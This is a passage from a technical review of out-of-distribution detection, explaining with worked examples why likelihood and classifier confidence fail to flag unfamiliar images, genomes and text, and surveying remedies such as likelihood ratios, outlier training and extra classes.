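The entropy of real images is unknown, but the results for Glow put some limits on it. A model's average negative log-likelihood on a source can't be lower than the source's entropy. The Glow model that Nalisnick and colleagues trained on house numbers averaged 2.057 bits per value on them, so their entropy is at most about 2.057 bits per value. The Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 averaged 2.389 bits on house numbers. At least 0.33 bits of this is divergence, or about 700 nats per image. The CIFAR-10 model was therefore a very poor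 model of house numbers, but it still gave them higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 photographs.

The 3.464 bits for photographs are harder to divide into entropy and model error. A larger Glow model reached 3.35 bits, so at least 0.11 bits per value, or about 230 nats per image, came from the smaller model's errors. It is unclear how the remaining 3.35 bits divide. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem ran no experiments, and they mention the difficulty of estimating entropy for such long strings as an obstacle.

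The decomposition suggests a remedy, which is to subtract the log-likelihood under a second, more general model. Both scores contain −H(Q) on average, so the subtraction cancels it. This may be why likelihood ratios have worked well on genomes and other data. A file compressor can replace the second model, since a varied image compresses to a larger file than a plain one.

But the correction can also do harm. *Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* (2022) reports that, for a VAE trained on Fashion-MNIST, correcting for image complexity raised the AUROC for MNIST digits from 0.165 to 0.932. The same correction lowered the AUROC from 1.000 to 0.508 for LSUN, a collection of photographs of scenes, and from 1.000 to 0.490 for pure noise. Noise probably stood out under the plain likelihood because of its high entropy, and the correction removed that signal.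 The lowest AUROC for the paper's own method across eight sets of unfamiliar images was 0.887.

### Estimation error

Zhang and colleagues attribute these high likelihoods to errors in the model, not to a flaw in likelihood itself. They argue that nobody would expect to draw an image of a house number from the source of CIFAR-10, even with infinitely many draws. If so, an exact model would give every such image a probability of zero, and flagging low-likelihood images would work perfectly. They concede that nobody can test their assumption about the source.

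A discrete example shows how a good model could be so wrong about house numbers. Suppose a source produces a million valid strings with equal probability and never produces another 10,000 invalid strings. An exact model gives each valid string a probability of 10⁻⁶. Now suppose a model takes 1% of the total probability evenly from the valid strings and spreads it evenly over the invalid ones. Each invalid string then has a probability of 0.01 / 10,000, or 10⁻⁶, which is higher than the 0.99 × 10⁻⁶ that each valid string has.

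This model is excellent by the usual measures. Its average loss on valid strings is 13.8255 nats, against 13.8155 for an exact model, and 99% of its samples are valid. But a low-likelihood alarm has an AUROC of 0, the worst possible. With m valid and n invalid strings, a model needs to misplace only a little more than n / (m + n) of the probability to produce this AUROC.

For longer strings, the required error becomes extremely small. Suppose there are 10³⁰ good sentences of 20 tokens, all equally likely, and 50,000 strings that repeat a single token 20 times. If a model misplaces 5 × 10⁻²⁶ of its probability on the repeated strings, spread evenly, each one is as likely as a good sentence. This error is too small to detect on any held-out set, and no realistic number of samples from the model would contain one of the repeated strings.

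A language model can't avoid such errors entirely, because softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero. Training also does little to shrink them. The training objective penalises a model very heavily for giving a training string almost no probability, but it penalises misplaced probability only to the extent that this lowers the probability of the training strings. In the last example, that reduction is next to nothing.

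Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, found that flows learn correlations between neighbouring pixels that aren't specific to the training images. A model that has mostly learned that neighbouring pixels tend to be alike will give a high likelihood to any smooth image. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which replacing Glow's convolutional layers, which process small patches, with fully connected ones improved the detection of unfamiliar images but lowered the likelihood of familiar ones.

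Zhang and colleagues then trained a PixelCNN++ model with an extra term that lowered the likelihood of a chosen set of unfamiliar images. The likelihood of the familiar images stayed high. They conclude that a model can fit the familiar images equally well while giving the unfamiliar ones low likelihood, but that ordinary training fails to find such a model.

However, the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations. Under both, house numbers have a tiny total probability, so lowering their likelihood in the model would barely change the likelihood of familiar images, even if house numbers really had a high likelihood under the true source.

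Zhang and colleagues offer further arguments against the idea that the true source could produce house numbers. If it could, no test would perfectly separate house numbers from CIFAR-10 images. This is correct, but the unavoidable error might be as small as the chance of drawing a house number from CIFAR-10. They also show that a worse model could then detect better than an exact one. They treated one Glow model as the true source and trained a second one on 40,000 of its samples. The second model was clearly worse, at 3.67 bits per value against 3.45, but its AUROC for detecting celebrity faces was 0.98 against 0.96. This can happen because the best score for two known sources is the ratio of their probabilities, rather than the likelihood alone, and an error in the model can by chance move the likelihood closer to that ratio.

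Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) argue instead, in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, that a likelihood test can fail even when the model is well calibrated. They start from the difference between the typical set and the region of highest density, and they base their argument on the success of a new test. It transforms the training images into white noise and flags any input that doesn't look like white noise after the same transformation. Zhang and colleagues reply that such tests may work because they compensate for the model's known error of giving certain inputs too much probability.

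Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem take a middle position, accepting that poor fit may be part of the problem. An exact model would give a log-likelihood of minus infinity to any string its source never produces, and no difference in entropy could make up for that, but real models give such strings finite log-likelihoods.

The assumption that unfamiliar strings are impossible seems weaker for text than for house numbers. A collection of web pages may well include a page of one word repeated a thousand times, or a page of random characters. An exact model of that collection would give such strings a positive probability, so the difference in entropy would matter even without estimation error. Zhang and colleagues' explanation fits better for a rule that the source never breaks, such as the check bit, because any probability that a model gives to a violation is an error.

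### No test works against every source

Zhang and colleagues prove that no score, including any replacement for the likelihood, works against every possible alternative source. For any test that computes one number from one string, there is another source on which the test does no better than guessing, even if the test uses exact knowledge of the training source. The only condition is that the test gives the same number to at least two strings that the training source can produce, as practically every test does.

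The proof constructs the other source from the training source. For each score, it moves the total probability of the strings with that score onto only some of them. The new source produces each score exactly as often as the training source does, so every threshold flags both sources equally often.

The DNA source that produces only A and T is an example. In the training source, C, G and T are equally likely, so replacing every C and G with T doesn't change a string's likelihood. The likelihood and the typicality test therefore both have an AUROC of 0.5. But a person would notice within a few strings that two bases are missing, and a test that counts Cs and Gs would detect the source almost perfectly. That test would miss a source that produces all four bases in the right proportions but always in alphabetical order.

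The typicality experiments include a real case of this trade-off. One rival test, maximum mean discrepancy, compares image features in addition to using the generative model. With the PixelCNN trained on clothing and batches of ten images, this test flagged every batch of printed letters, which the typicality test missed. But it flagged only 27% of the batches of handwritten digits, while the typicality test flagged all of them.

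A developer therefore has to decide which unfamiliar strings matter before choosing a score. If the developer can describe those strings with a probability distribution, the likelihood ratio is the best possible test for that distribution, though the same test may be useless for another.

### Coordinates, tokens and learned representations

Le Lan and Dinh's argument that a change of coordinates can reorder an exact model's densities is easy to follow in one dimension. A density is probability per unit of length, so stretching a region lowers its density and squeezing it raises the density. If z = f(x) is a smooth reversible change of coordinates, then

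density of z = density of x / |f′(x)|

Suppose x lies between 0 and 1 and has density 2x. The density is 0.2 at x = 0.1 and 1.8 at x = 0.9, so 0.1 looks more unusual. If we record x² instead, both points have density 1. If we record x⁴, the density is 50 at the point where x = 0.1 and about 0.6 at the point where x = 0.9, so 0.9 now looks more unusual, although the two points still describe the same events.

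Le Lan and Dinh also prove that fixing the overall distribution doesn't help, because in two or more dimensions one can swap the densities of an ordinary point and an abnormal one without changing that distribution.

Zhang and colleagues answer that no change of coordinates can give a positive density to a point that the source never produces. Le Lan and Dinh doubt that real sources rule out any point completely, since even very slight Gaussian noise in the images would give every possible picture a positive density.

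The proof doesn't apply to strings, where the comparable choice is which inputs to count as the same. Besides tokenization, Le Lan and Dinh mention lemmatization, which replaces each word with its dictionary form, and the choice of language. Suppose a model gives the next word a probability of 0.05 for "often" and 0.02 each for "walks", "walked" and "walking", so "often" is the most probable of these words. Lemmatization turns the three verb forms into "walk", which has a probability of 0.06 and is therefore more probable than "often".

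Perplexity also depends on the tokenizer, even when the likelihood stays the same. A text with a log-likelihood of −20 nats has a perplexity of 7.4 if one tokenizer splits it into ten tokens, and 54.6 if another splits it into five. A threshold on perplexity therefore makes sense only for a fixed tokenizer.

Some researchers compute a likelihood on a learned representation instead of the raw symbols, for example on the list of numbers that a neural network computes from a string. They do this hoping that the representation keeps meaning and drops spelling or pixel noise. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem point to some evidence for a related idea, from flows that model images on a surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. When trained on clothing, these flows gave handwritten digits a lower likelihood.

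For strings, however, using a learned representation introduces a problem that the raw data didn't have. The representation is continuous, so its likelihood is a density, and the argument about coordinates applies again. Le Lan and Dinh say that it applies even if the representation contains only information relevant to the task. A density on learned features may still work well in practice if training happens to arrange the features suitably. Better modelling of the density can't guarantee this, so the method has to be tested on the kinds of unfamiliar strings that matter.

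### Short and repetitive strings

Strings vary in length, while pictures in one collection usually all have the same size, and this causes a separate failure. Likelihood never rises as a string grows, so short strings have an advantage. Suppose a good translation has 20 tokens and the model assigns each a probability of 0.5. Its likelihood is 0.5²⁰, or about 10⁻⁶. If the model also assigns a probability of 10⁻⁵ to stopping before the first token, the empty string is ten times more probable than the good translation. The model would produce an empty translation only once in 100,000 samples, so the problem might go unnoticed. If the good translation had 40 tokens, a stopping probability of one in a trillion would be enough to make the empty string more probable.

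Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, measured how often this happens in machine translation. Finding a model's most probable output is normally infeasible because there are too many candidates, so translation systems use beam search, which extends a small number of promising partial translations and can miss the most probable one. Stahlberg and Byrne made exact search feasible by relying on the fact that adding words to a partial translation can never raise its probability. Once a partial translation is less probable than the most probable complete one found so far, the search can discard every translation that begins with it.

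They ran exact search on 2,169 English sentences from news articles, using a standard Transformer that translated into German. For 51.8% of the sentences, the most probable translation was the empty string. Exact search scored 2.1 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100. Beam search with ten candidates scored 30.3, and it did better only because it missed the most probable translation for 57.7% of the sentences.

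The problem occurred in three types of network. The empty translation was the most probable output for 47.7% of sentences with an older recurrent network, 41.2% with a convolutional one, and 25.8% with a larger and better Transformer. As expected from the arithmetic, longer sentences were more affected, and the empty translation was the most probable for nearly all sentences of more than 40 tokens.

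To prevent very short outputs, Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be longer than a quarter of the source sentence, but many of the most likely ones were still less than half as long as the source. Dividing the log-likelihood by the translation's length worked better. On the part of the test set where exact search finished in time, it raised the BLEU score of exact search from 27.2 to 36.4, slightly below the 37.0 of ordinary beam search.

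Stahlberg and Byrne call the empty translations model errors, which is right in the sense that an empty string is never a correct translation. But an exact model might also give the empty string the highest probability, just as a rare bad abstract could become the mode in the earlier example. This may well happen if just one in every 100,000 training pairs has an accidentally empty translation. Stahlberg and Byrne mention noisy training data as one of several proposed causes, along with poor calibration and the training objective. Comparing the model's probability for an empty output with the share of empty outputs in its training data would help to separate these causes.

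These systems date from 2018 and 2019, and more recent language models often concentrate their probability on fewer tokens, especially after instruction tuning. This should make short answers more likely than the empty string. If each token has a probability of 0.95, a 20-token answer has a likelihood of 0.36, which the empty string is unlikely to exceed. A 300-token answer at the same rate has a likelihood of only 2 × 10⁻⁷, so the empty string could again be more likely, even if the model gives only a small probability to stopping immediately.

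Repetitive strings get high likelihood for a different reason, which is that the model can predict each repeat from the text before it. Suppose a model gives a 20-token sentence a log-likelihood of −60 nats, or 3 nats of loss per token. If the text then repeats the sentence nine more times, the model may soon give each token a probability of 0.95, so that each repeat lowers the log-likelihood by only about 1 nat. The whole text of 200 tokens then has a log-likelihood of −69 nats and a perplexity of 1.4, while an ordinary text of that length would have −600 nats and a perplexity of 20. Similarly, the Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 gave the plain grey image a higher likelihood than it gave the average photograph or house number.

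Dividing by the number of tokens, the usual correction for length, makes this worse. The single sentence has a raw log-likelihood 9 nats higher than that of the tenfold repetition, but the repetition has a much lower loss per token, 0.35 nats against 3. A typicality test would flag the repetition because 0.35 is far from the usual value. For the same reason, it would flag the passage from *Alice in Wonderland* that Llama 3.1 8B had memorised, even though there is nothing wrong with that text.

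## Why is a classifier confident where it has seen no data?

Training a classifier lowers the average of −ln p(y | x) over the training strings, where y is the correct label of x. This loss falls when the classifier gives the correct label more probability. The average doesn't include strings outside the training set, so two classifiers that give the same probabilities for every training string have the same loss, even if one has a confidence of 0.5 on all other strings and the other has 0.999.

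Training often pushes a classifier towards higher confidence. Suppose "great" occurs only in the positive reviews of a training set and is the only evidence the classifier uses. If the word adds 1 nat to the logit for "positive", the confidence in such a review is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If it adds 5 nats, the confidence is 0.993 and the loss is 0.007, so training increases the weight. With that same weight, the classifier labels a tax form that mentions Great Britain a positive review with a confidence of 0.993.

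Li and colleagues produced the same effect with pictures. They trained a small network to separate cars from trucks and then gave it pictures of dogs. It labelled dogs as trucks with nearly the same confidence as it had for real trucks.

### Scaling an input outward

ReLU networks are a common type of network built from units that output max(0, t), where t is the unit's input. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that multiplying almost any input by a large enough number, which moves it far from the data, brings such a network's confidence as close to 1 as one likes.

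The proof has three steps. As long as the same units stay switched on, every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant:

zₖ(x) = vₖ · x + aₖ

The patterns of active units therefore divide the input space into finitely many regions, each with its own vₖ and aₖ. These regions are convex, which means that a straight line that leaves one can't return to it. If we multiply x by a growing number α, the input moves outward along a straight line, and since it can't revisit a region, it must eventually stay in one of them for good. In that region,

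zₖ(αx) = α (vₖ · x) + aₖ

so the gap between the largest logit and any other grows in proportion to α. If the gap between two classes is 0.2 at α = 1 and the constants are equal, the confidence is 0.55. At α = 10 the gap is 2 and the confidence is 0.88, and at α = 50 it is 0.99995.

"Almost any" excludes directions in which two classes tie exactly. The theorem also requires that no two classes have the same vₖ in a region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition for a normally trained network. If all logits are divided by a constant, a common way to lower a classifier's confidence, the input only has to move further out to reach the same confidence.

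To measure how far this is, they also multiplied images of random noise by increasing factors until the classifier's confidence reached 99.9%. Over 10,000 trials, the median factor was 1.5 for a classifier trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for one trained on house numbers.

In a radial basis function network, by contrast, each logit is a weighted sum of terms that shrink towards zero as the input moves away from the training examples. Far from all the training examples, every logit is close to zero, so each of the K classes gets a probability of about 1/K.

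The theorem doesn't apply literally to strings, because a string can't be multiplied by a number. A text classifier looks up each token in a finite table of vectors, its embeddings, so there are only finitely many possible inputs of a given length and their logits have a maximum. Many text classifiers also use layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside the network to a fixed spread. The logits then stay bounded however far the input is from the training data, as Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) point out in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) proves a similar result for fully trained networks in the limit of infinite width.

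But a bound on the logits doesn't guarantee low confidence, since a gap of 10 nats already gives a confidence of 0.99995. Images have bounded pixel values too, yet when Hein and colleagues forced their scaled noise images back into the valid range, the ordinary classifiers still had a confidence above 95% for at least 98.7% of them.

### Repeating a word

Although a string can't be scaled, it can be made longer. Suppose a classifier adds up the evidence from each word, as the film-review classifier in Jurafsky and Martin's example does with its word counts. If "great" adds 0.4 nats in favour of "positive" and both labels start out equally probable, one "great" gives a confidence of 1 / (1 + exp(−0.4)), or 0.60. Twenty of them give 8 nats and a confidence of 0.9997, even though a real review is unlikely to consist of the word "great" twenty times.

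Adding the evidence from each word is correct when the words are independent given the class, as the class bits were. Twenty different words, each contributing 0.4 nats, could justify a confidence of 0.9997. But a reviewer who has written "great" once is likely to write it again, so the second occurrence is weaker evidence than the first. If the repeats carried no information, the confidence should stay at 0.60. A classifier has little chance to learn this from ordinary reviews, because they rarely contain the same word twenty times in a row.

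A classifier could instead average the evidence over the words. With the same weight, its confidence would be 0.60 for any number of "greats", but its confidence on ordinary text would be too low. In a 100-word review with ten words worth 0.4 nats each and 90 neutral ones, the evidence adds up to 4 nats, for a confidence of 0.98. The average is only 0.04 nats, for a confidence of 0.51. To reach 0.98 on such reviews with averaging, training would have to make the weights a hundred times larger, raising each of the ten words from 0.4 to 40 nats. A string that consists only of "great" would then have a logit of 40, and a confidence of almost 1, whether it contained the word once or twenty times.

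*Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (2026) still uses a summed score. It groups validation texts by the absolute value of this score and uses the share of correct labels in each group as the classifier's confidence. This is better than trusting the sigmoid because it relies on measured accuracy. But the measurement holds only for texts like those in the validation set, and a text whose score comes from repetition may not resemble them.

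### Deleting words until nonsense remains

Short strings can cause the same problem in neural networks. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly deleted the word whose removal seemed to matter least to the model's confidence in its original answer, until any further deletion would have changed that answer. They also explored several deletion orders in parallel to find the shortest possible inputs.

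They tested three tasks. In SQuAD, a model answers a question by selecting words from a paragraph. In SNLI, as in Multi-NLI, it labels the relation between two sentences. In VQA, it answers a question about a picture. They shortened the question in SQuAD and VQA and the second sentence in SNLI, and left the rest of the input intact.

One SQuAD question was "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" The model answered correctly with a confidence of 0.78. After the deletions, the whole question was "did", and the model gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91. Across the tasks, confidence on the shortened inputs was similar to confidence on the originals. Crowd workers who saw the shortened inputs did much worse on most of them:

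| Task | Average words left | Human score, original (%) | Human score, shortened (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 2.3 | 80.6 | 31.7 |
| SNLI, sentence follows | 1.5 (all SNLI) | 76.4 | 27.7 |
| SNLI, neither | 1.5 (all SNLI) | 55.4 | 52.7 |
| SNLI, contradiction | 1.5 (all SNLI) | 76.2 | 60.6 |
| VQA | 2.3 | 76.1 | 40.6 |

The models kept their original answers because the search rejected any deletion that changed them. The surprising result is that such short inputs exist for so many examples and that confidence stays high on them. Feng and colleagues attribute this to training, which never required low confidence on nonsense. Overfitting doesn't seem to be the cause, since SQuAD models saved earlier in training gave similar results.

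The problem can start with the first deleted word. In one example, a paragraph gave the practice grounds of two American football teams, and the question was "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" After "Broncos" was deleted, a reader could no longer tell which team the question was about, but the model's confidence hardly changed. It stayed at about 0.9 as more words were deleted, down to "Where did practice Super?", and fell only when "Where" was deleted too.

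These models are much older than today's language models. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) applied a related deletion test to models with roughly 8 to 70 billion parameters. It shortened prompts that contained worked examples, keeping only deletions that preserved the content of the output. It removed 65.3% of the characters on average, with up to 87% removed for the largest models and about half for the smallest. This is weak evidence that current models are confident about nonsense, because the test didn't measure confidence and a prompt can lose many characters and still make sense.

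### An uncertain label is different from an unfamiliar string

Li and colleagues argue that low confidence is the wrong signal for unfamiliar inputs. A review that praises the acting and condemns the plot is a familiar kind of text, but its label is uncertain. The classifier labels the tax form confidently, even though that kind of text is unfamiliar.

Li and colleagues found that classifiers trained on ImageNet can be unsure about pictures from the training source and confident about unfamiliar ones. The classifiers were unsure about ImageNet photographs that show objects from several classes. When the researchers used confidence to separate these photographs from pictures of unfamiliar classes, the AUROC was only about 0.6. For unfamiliar striped patterns, it was close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. They then tested 14 models on three collections of unfamiliar pictures, using a confidence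 threshold that accepted 95% of familiar pictures. On average, 66.5% of the unfamiliar pictures also passed.

BART had the same problem with text from SNLI and QNLI. In Li and colleagues' detailed results, 83% to 88% of QNLI examples passed as familiar, though their main text gives the figure as more than 92%.

Measuring how far an input's internal features are from those of the training data doesn't solve the problem if the network never learned the relevant features. The classifier of airplanes, cats and trucks was 95% accurate on those classes, but its features for dogs and cats overlapped, so using distance to detect dogs gave an AUROC of only 0.537.

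To measure how much of the error comes from such overlap, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle" on the features of four ImageNet classifiers. The oracle was a linear classifier that learned from labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar pictures, which a real detector wouldn't have. It still couldn't fully separate the two groups on the harder collections. Li and colleagues treat the remaining error as unavoidable for any method that uses these features, which is slightly too strong because a non-linear classifier might find differences that a linear one misses.

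A second experiment examined features that the network did learn. The usual distance, the Mahalanobis distance, scales each direction in the feature space by how much the training data vary along it. When Li and colleagues used examples of the unfamiliar pictures to choose how many of the main directions to keep, the AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that worked best for one unfamiliar collection made detection worse for others, so a developer who doesn't know which pictures will arrive can't make this choice in advance.

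*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026), a preprint, found a similar gap in text. It used RoBERTa, a pre-trained language model, to classify posts from online discussion groups, and left one group, about Macintosh hardware, out of the classifier's training data. Two measures of distance from familiar posts detected the Macintosh posts with AUROCs of 0.51 and 0.57, while a linear classifier trained on labelled examples of familiar and Macintosh posts reached 0.91 on the same features. The features therefore contained much of the information needed to detect the Macintosh posts, but the distance measures didn't capture it.

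Distance worked much better on text of a very different kind. With a RoBERTa model trained on sentences from film reviews, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.93 for discussion posts and 0.94 for news articles. In most of Balachandran's tests with similar but unseen classes, the best detector scored only 0.02 to 0.10 below the classifier with labels. Li and colleagues' objection therefore seems right in principle, but in practice the loss in detection performance ranges from very small to nearly total.

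A poor score can also come from a faulty test. In one set of scanned documents, Balachandran's detector had an AUROC of 0.326 for memos, which is worse than guessing. Memos were supposed to be unfamiliar to the model, but they belonged to a class in its training data. After Balachandran removed memos from the training data and retrained the model, the AUROC was 0.911.

### A better generative model can be a worse detector

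Li and colleagues extend their argument to generative models, whose likelihood describes only the training source. In their simplest example, each input is a single number. Familiar numbers follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones a bell curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. When low likelihood is treated as a sign of unfamiliarity, a model that matches the familiar curve exactly has an AUROC of 0.855. Moving the model's centre to −3 raises the AUROC to 0.921, the best possible value, even though the model then fits the familiar numbers 4.5 nats worse on average.

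The same thing can happen with strings. Suppose a familiar source writes 100 independent bits, each 1 with probability 0.6, and an unfamiliar source uses a probability of 0.8. An exact model of the familiar source assigns higher likelihoods to strings with more ones, so it gives the unfamiliar strings higher likelihoods, and its AUROC is about 0.001. A model that wrongly uses a probability of 0.4 assigns higher likelihoods to strings with more zeros and has an AUROC of 0.999, even though it is 8.1 nats per string worse on the familiar data. The wrong model does better here only because the unfamiliar source happens to produce more ones than the familiar source. If the unfamiliar source used a probability of 0.4 instead, the wrong model's AUROC would be about 0.002 and the exact model's about 0.998.

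Li and colleagues observed this effect in trained models. They fitted a bell-shaped distribution to each ImageNet class in the features of an image classifier, then gradually replaced the measured spread of the features with an equal spread in every direction. As they did this, the distributions fitted familiar pictures steadily worse but detected unfamiliar classes steadily better. Among normalizing flows trained on celebrity faces, the worst-fitting models detected CIFAR-10 pictures poorly, but beyond a certain point detection declined as the fit improved.

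Likelihood is difficult to use for detecting unfamiliar data partly because it depends on details that are irrelevant to the task. Li and colleagues imagine a collection that is half dogs and half cats, with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 of cat. A model that learns the frequency of each breed gives a typical dog one hundredth the likelihood of a typical cat. A model of only the two categories would be better for detecting other animals.

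### Training on outliers

The most direct remedy is to include unfamiliar examples in training and penalise high confidence on them. Hein and colleagues used noise images, made by shuffling the pixels of training pictures or drawing pixels at random, and then blurring the result. In a stronger version, they altered each noise image slightly to make the classifier as confident as possible, and trained it to have low confidence on the altered images too. The table gives the average confidence of their CIFAR-10 classifiers, which cannot fall below 0.1.

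| Test images | Ordinary training | Training with noise | Training with altered noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (familiar) | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Altered noise | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 (other objects) | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |

Training with noise greatly reduced the classifier's confidence on house numbers, which were not in its training data, but made no difference to its confidence on photographs of other objects. Its error rate on familiar kinds of pictures didn't rise.

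Li and colleagues' main objection is that training on outliers can damage a classifier's performance on inputs it should label correctly. They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with photographs of other objects as outliers. It became better at detecting most unfamiliar classes, though not handwritten digits, but lost more than 10% accuracy on pictures that showed familiar objects in an altered style or quality. Hein and colleagues measured accuracy only on ordinary test pictures, so their results don't resolve this objection. Noise might do less damage than photographs, since it looks less like anything the classifier has to label.

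Feng and colleagues tried the remedy on text. They trained their models further on a mixture of normal inputs and the nonsense left after deletion, and rewarded them for spreading probability evenly over the answers when the input was nonsense. Accuracy on normal inputs stayed about the same. The shortest SQuAD question that preserved the answer grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words on average, and human scores on these shortened questions rose from 31.7% to 51.6%. The Tesla question, previously reduced to "did", was now reduced to "spend Astor money on?", with a confidence of 0.52. Training on inputs with randomly deleted words did not bring this improvement, so the choice of outliers mattered for text as well.

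### An extra class for everything else

A classifier can also have an extra label, "none of these". Li and colleagues agree that this is the most natural correction, but they doubt that anyone can collect suitable examples for it. They trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class, but failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

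Rashid and colleagues designed an extra class that doesn't depend entirely on examples. Its logit is a positively weighted sum of the squared internal features, so it grows faster than the ordinary logits, which are linear in those features. Suppose that when an input is scaled by t, an ordinary logit grows as 2t and the extra one as 0.1t². At t = 10 the ordinary logit is larger, 20 to 10, but at t = 40 the extra one is larger, 160 to 80. The researchers prove that for almost any input to a ReLU network, scaling it far enough gives the extra class the highest logit. They also show in a small example that a classifier trained only to be unsure about outliers can become confident again further away.

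This solves the problem in Hein and colleagues' theorem, but it offers little protection for strings. In a text classifier with layer normalisation, the features can't grow indefinitely, so the extra class may never overtake the others. For unfamiliar inputs closer to the data, Rashid and colleagues still train the extra class on a separate set of outliers, so Li and colleagues' objection about the choice of examples applies here too.

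### Ensembles and larger models

An ensemble consists of several networks trained separately, often from different random starting points. If they disagree about a string, this may mean that the training data didn't settle its label. Li and colleagues object that disagreement should shrink as the training data grow, even though unfamiliar strings remain. They tested this with a related method, which keeps the features of an image network fixed and estimates the uncertainty in its last layer. With more training data, this method became worse at detecting unfamiliar images and approached the performance of a single network.

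Their argument assumes that enough data will determine every parameter that matters. But a flexible text classifier can have parameters that the training data never affect. If a word is absent from the training source, no number of training strings will determine its weight, and separately trained networks may keep different values for it. An ensemble of these networks could therefore still detect the word, however much data they were trained on.

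But separate networks can also make the same mistake. Feng and colleagues used one network to create shortened SNLI inputs, then gave 50 from each of the three classes to a network with a different architecture. The second network gave the same label as the first for 81.3% of them. In an ensemble, the two would usually have agreed about inputs that people found nearly meaningless.

Larger models trained on more varied data are better at detecting unfamiliar inputs because they learn more features that might separate them from familiar ones. In Li and colleagues' tests, 77% of pictures from unfamiliar ImageNet classes passed the confidence threshold with a standard network, and 56% with the largest model. Even with the largest model's features, the oracle's AUROC was more than 5 percentage points short of perfect. Detection improved sharply when a model's earlier training had included the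 supposedly unfamiliar classes. This may help a text classifier built on a language model that has already processed much of the web, but a test with well-known topics could then overstate how well the classifier would detect something new.

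## Which score recognises unfamiliar text and genomes, and does combining them help?

Likelihood and confidence miss different kinds of unfamiliar strings, so the better score depends on how a string differs from the training data. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* tested this on English text. It divides a string's properties into background features, which have the same distribution in every class, and class features, which don't. In a film review, the word "movie" is background, while "beautifully" is evidence for the label. A background shift changes mainly the background features, such as when a film-review classifier receives book reviews. A semantic shift brings in new classes, such as when a flight-booking system receives a request for a meal voucher.

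If the two kinds of features are independent, then

p(x) = p · p(class features)

p(y | x) ∝ p(class features | y) · p(y)

The background cancels in the second formula, so a background shift can greatly lower the likelihood without changing the confidence.

The earlier source of 100 class bits and 900 background bits shows how much the two scores can differ. If coin flips replace the background bits, the likelihood detects the change almost perfectly, while the confidence has an AUROC of 0.5. If the background instead stays normal but a third class appears whose 100 class bits are coin flips, about 50 of those bits are ones. The new strings therefore fit neither known class well, and low confidence detects them with an AUROC of about 0.86. Their log-likelihood is only about 2 nats lower on average, and the background already makes it vary by 20 nats, so the likelihood's AUROC is about 0.53.

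### Fourteen pairs of text collections

For each training collection, the researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa (110 million parameters) as the classifier and GPT-2 (117 million) as the generative model. They then tried to separate held-out texts in that collection from texts in another, using either RoBERTa's confidence or GPT-2's perplexity. They preferred perplexity to raw likelihood because likelihood depended heavily on a text's length.

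SST-2 and IMDB contain film reviews, and Yelp contains reviews of businesses. SNLI, Multi-NLI and RTE contain pairs of sentences, labelled by whether one follows from the other. The last column gives the change in the classifier's accuracy, in percentage points, from the original texts to the new ones.

| Training texts | New texts | AUROC, perplexity | AUROC, confidence | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
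| **Background shift** | | | | |
| SNLI | RTE | 0.946 | 0.787 | −22.6 |
| SNLI | Multi-NLI | 0.967 | 0.756 | −12.2 |
| Yelp | SST-2 | 0.989 | 0.859 | −9.3 |
| Multi-NLI | RTE | 0.680 | 0.765 | −8.3 |
| IMDB | SST-2 | 0.969 | 0.826 | −6.3 |
| Yelp | IMDB | 0.866 | 0.618 | −5.0 |
| Multi-NLI | SNLI | 0.757 | 0.561 | −4.4 |
| SST-2 | IMDB | 0.979 | 0.662 | −1.8 |
| IMDB | Yelp | 0.779 | 0.671 | −0.1 |
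| SST-2 | Yelp | 0.987 | 0.575 | +0.6 |
| RTE | Multi-NLI | 0.814 | 0.555 | +2.2 |
| RTE | SNLI | 0.812 | 0.451 | +6.9 |
| **Semantic shift** | | | | |
| News, 5 topics | News, 36 other topics | 0.602 | 0.789 | |
| Wikipedia, 4 classes | Wikipedia, 10 other classes | 0.754 | 0.888 | |

Perplexity did better in 11 of the 12 background shifts, and confidence did better in both semantic shifts. The evidence for semantic shifts is much more limited because it comes from only two pairs.

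The accuracy column suggests that confidence tracked how accurate the classifier was on the new source, which is useful even where confidence failed to detect that source. In the five pairs where accuracy fell by more than 6 points, confidence had an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.86, compared with 0.45 to 0.67 in the other seven. The classifier trained on SST-2 was slightly more accurate on Yelp reviews than on SST-2 text, so lower confidence on the reviews would have been unwarranted. The researchers suggest that adapting the classifier may be a better response to a background shift than detecting it.

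They also varied the size of each shift. They appended 25 to 200 words of Wikipedia text to familiar SST-2 sentences and the same number of words from online comments to unfamiliar ones. Perplexity separated the two groups better as the appended text grew. Classifier confidence got better at separating familiar from unfamiliar text as they moved more news topics out of the training data.

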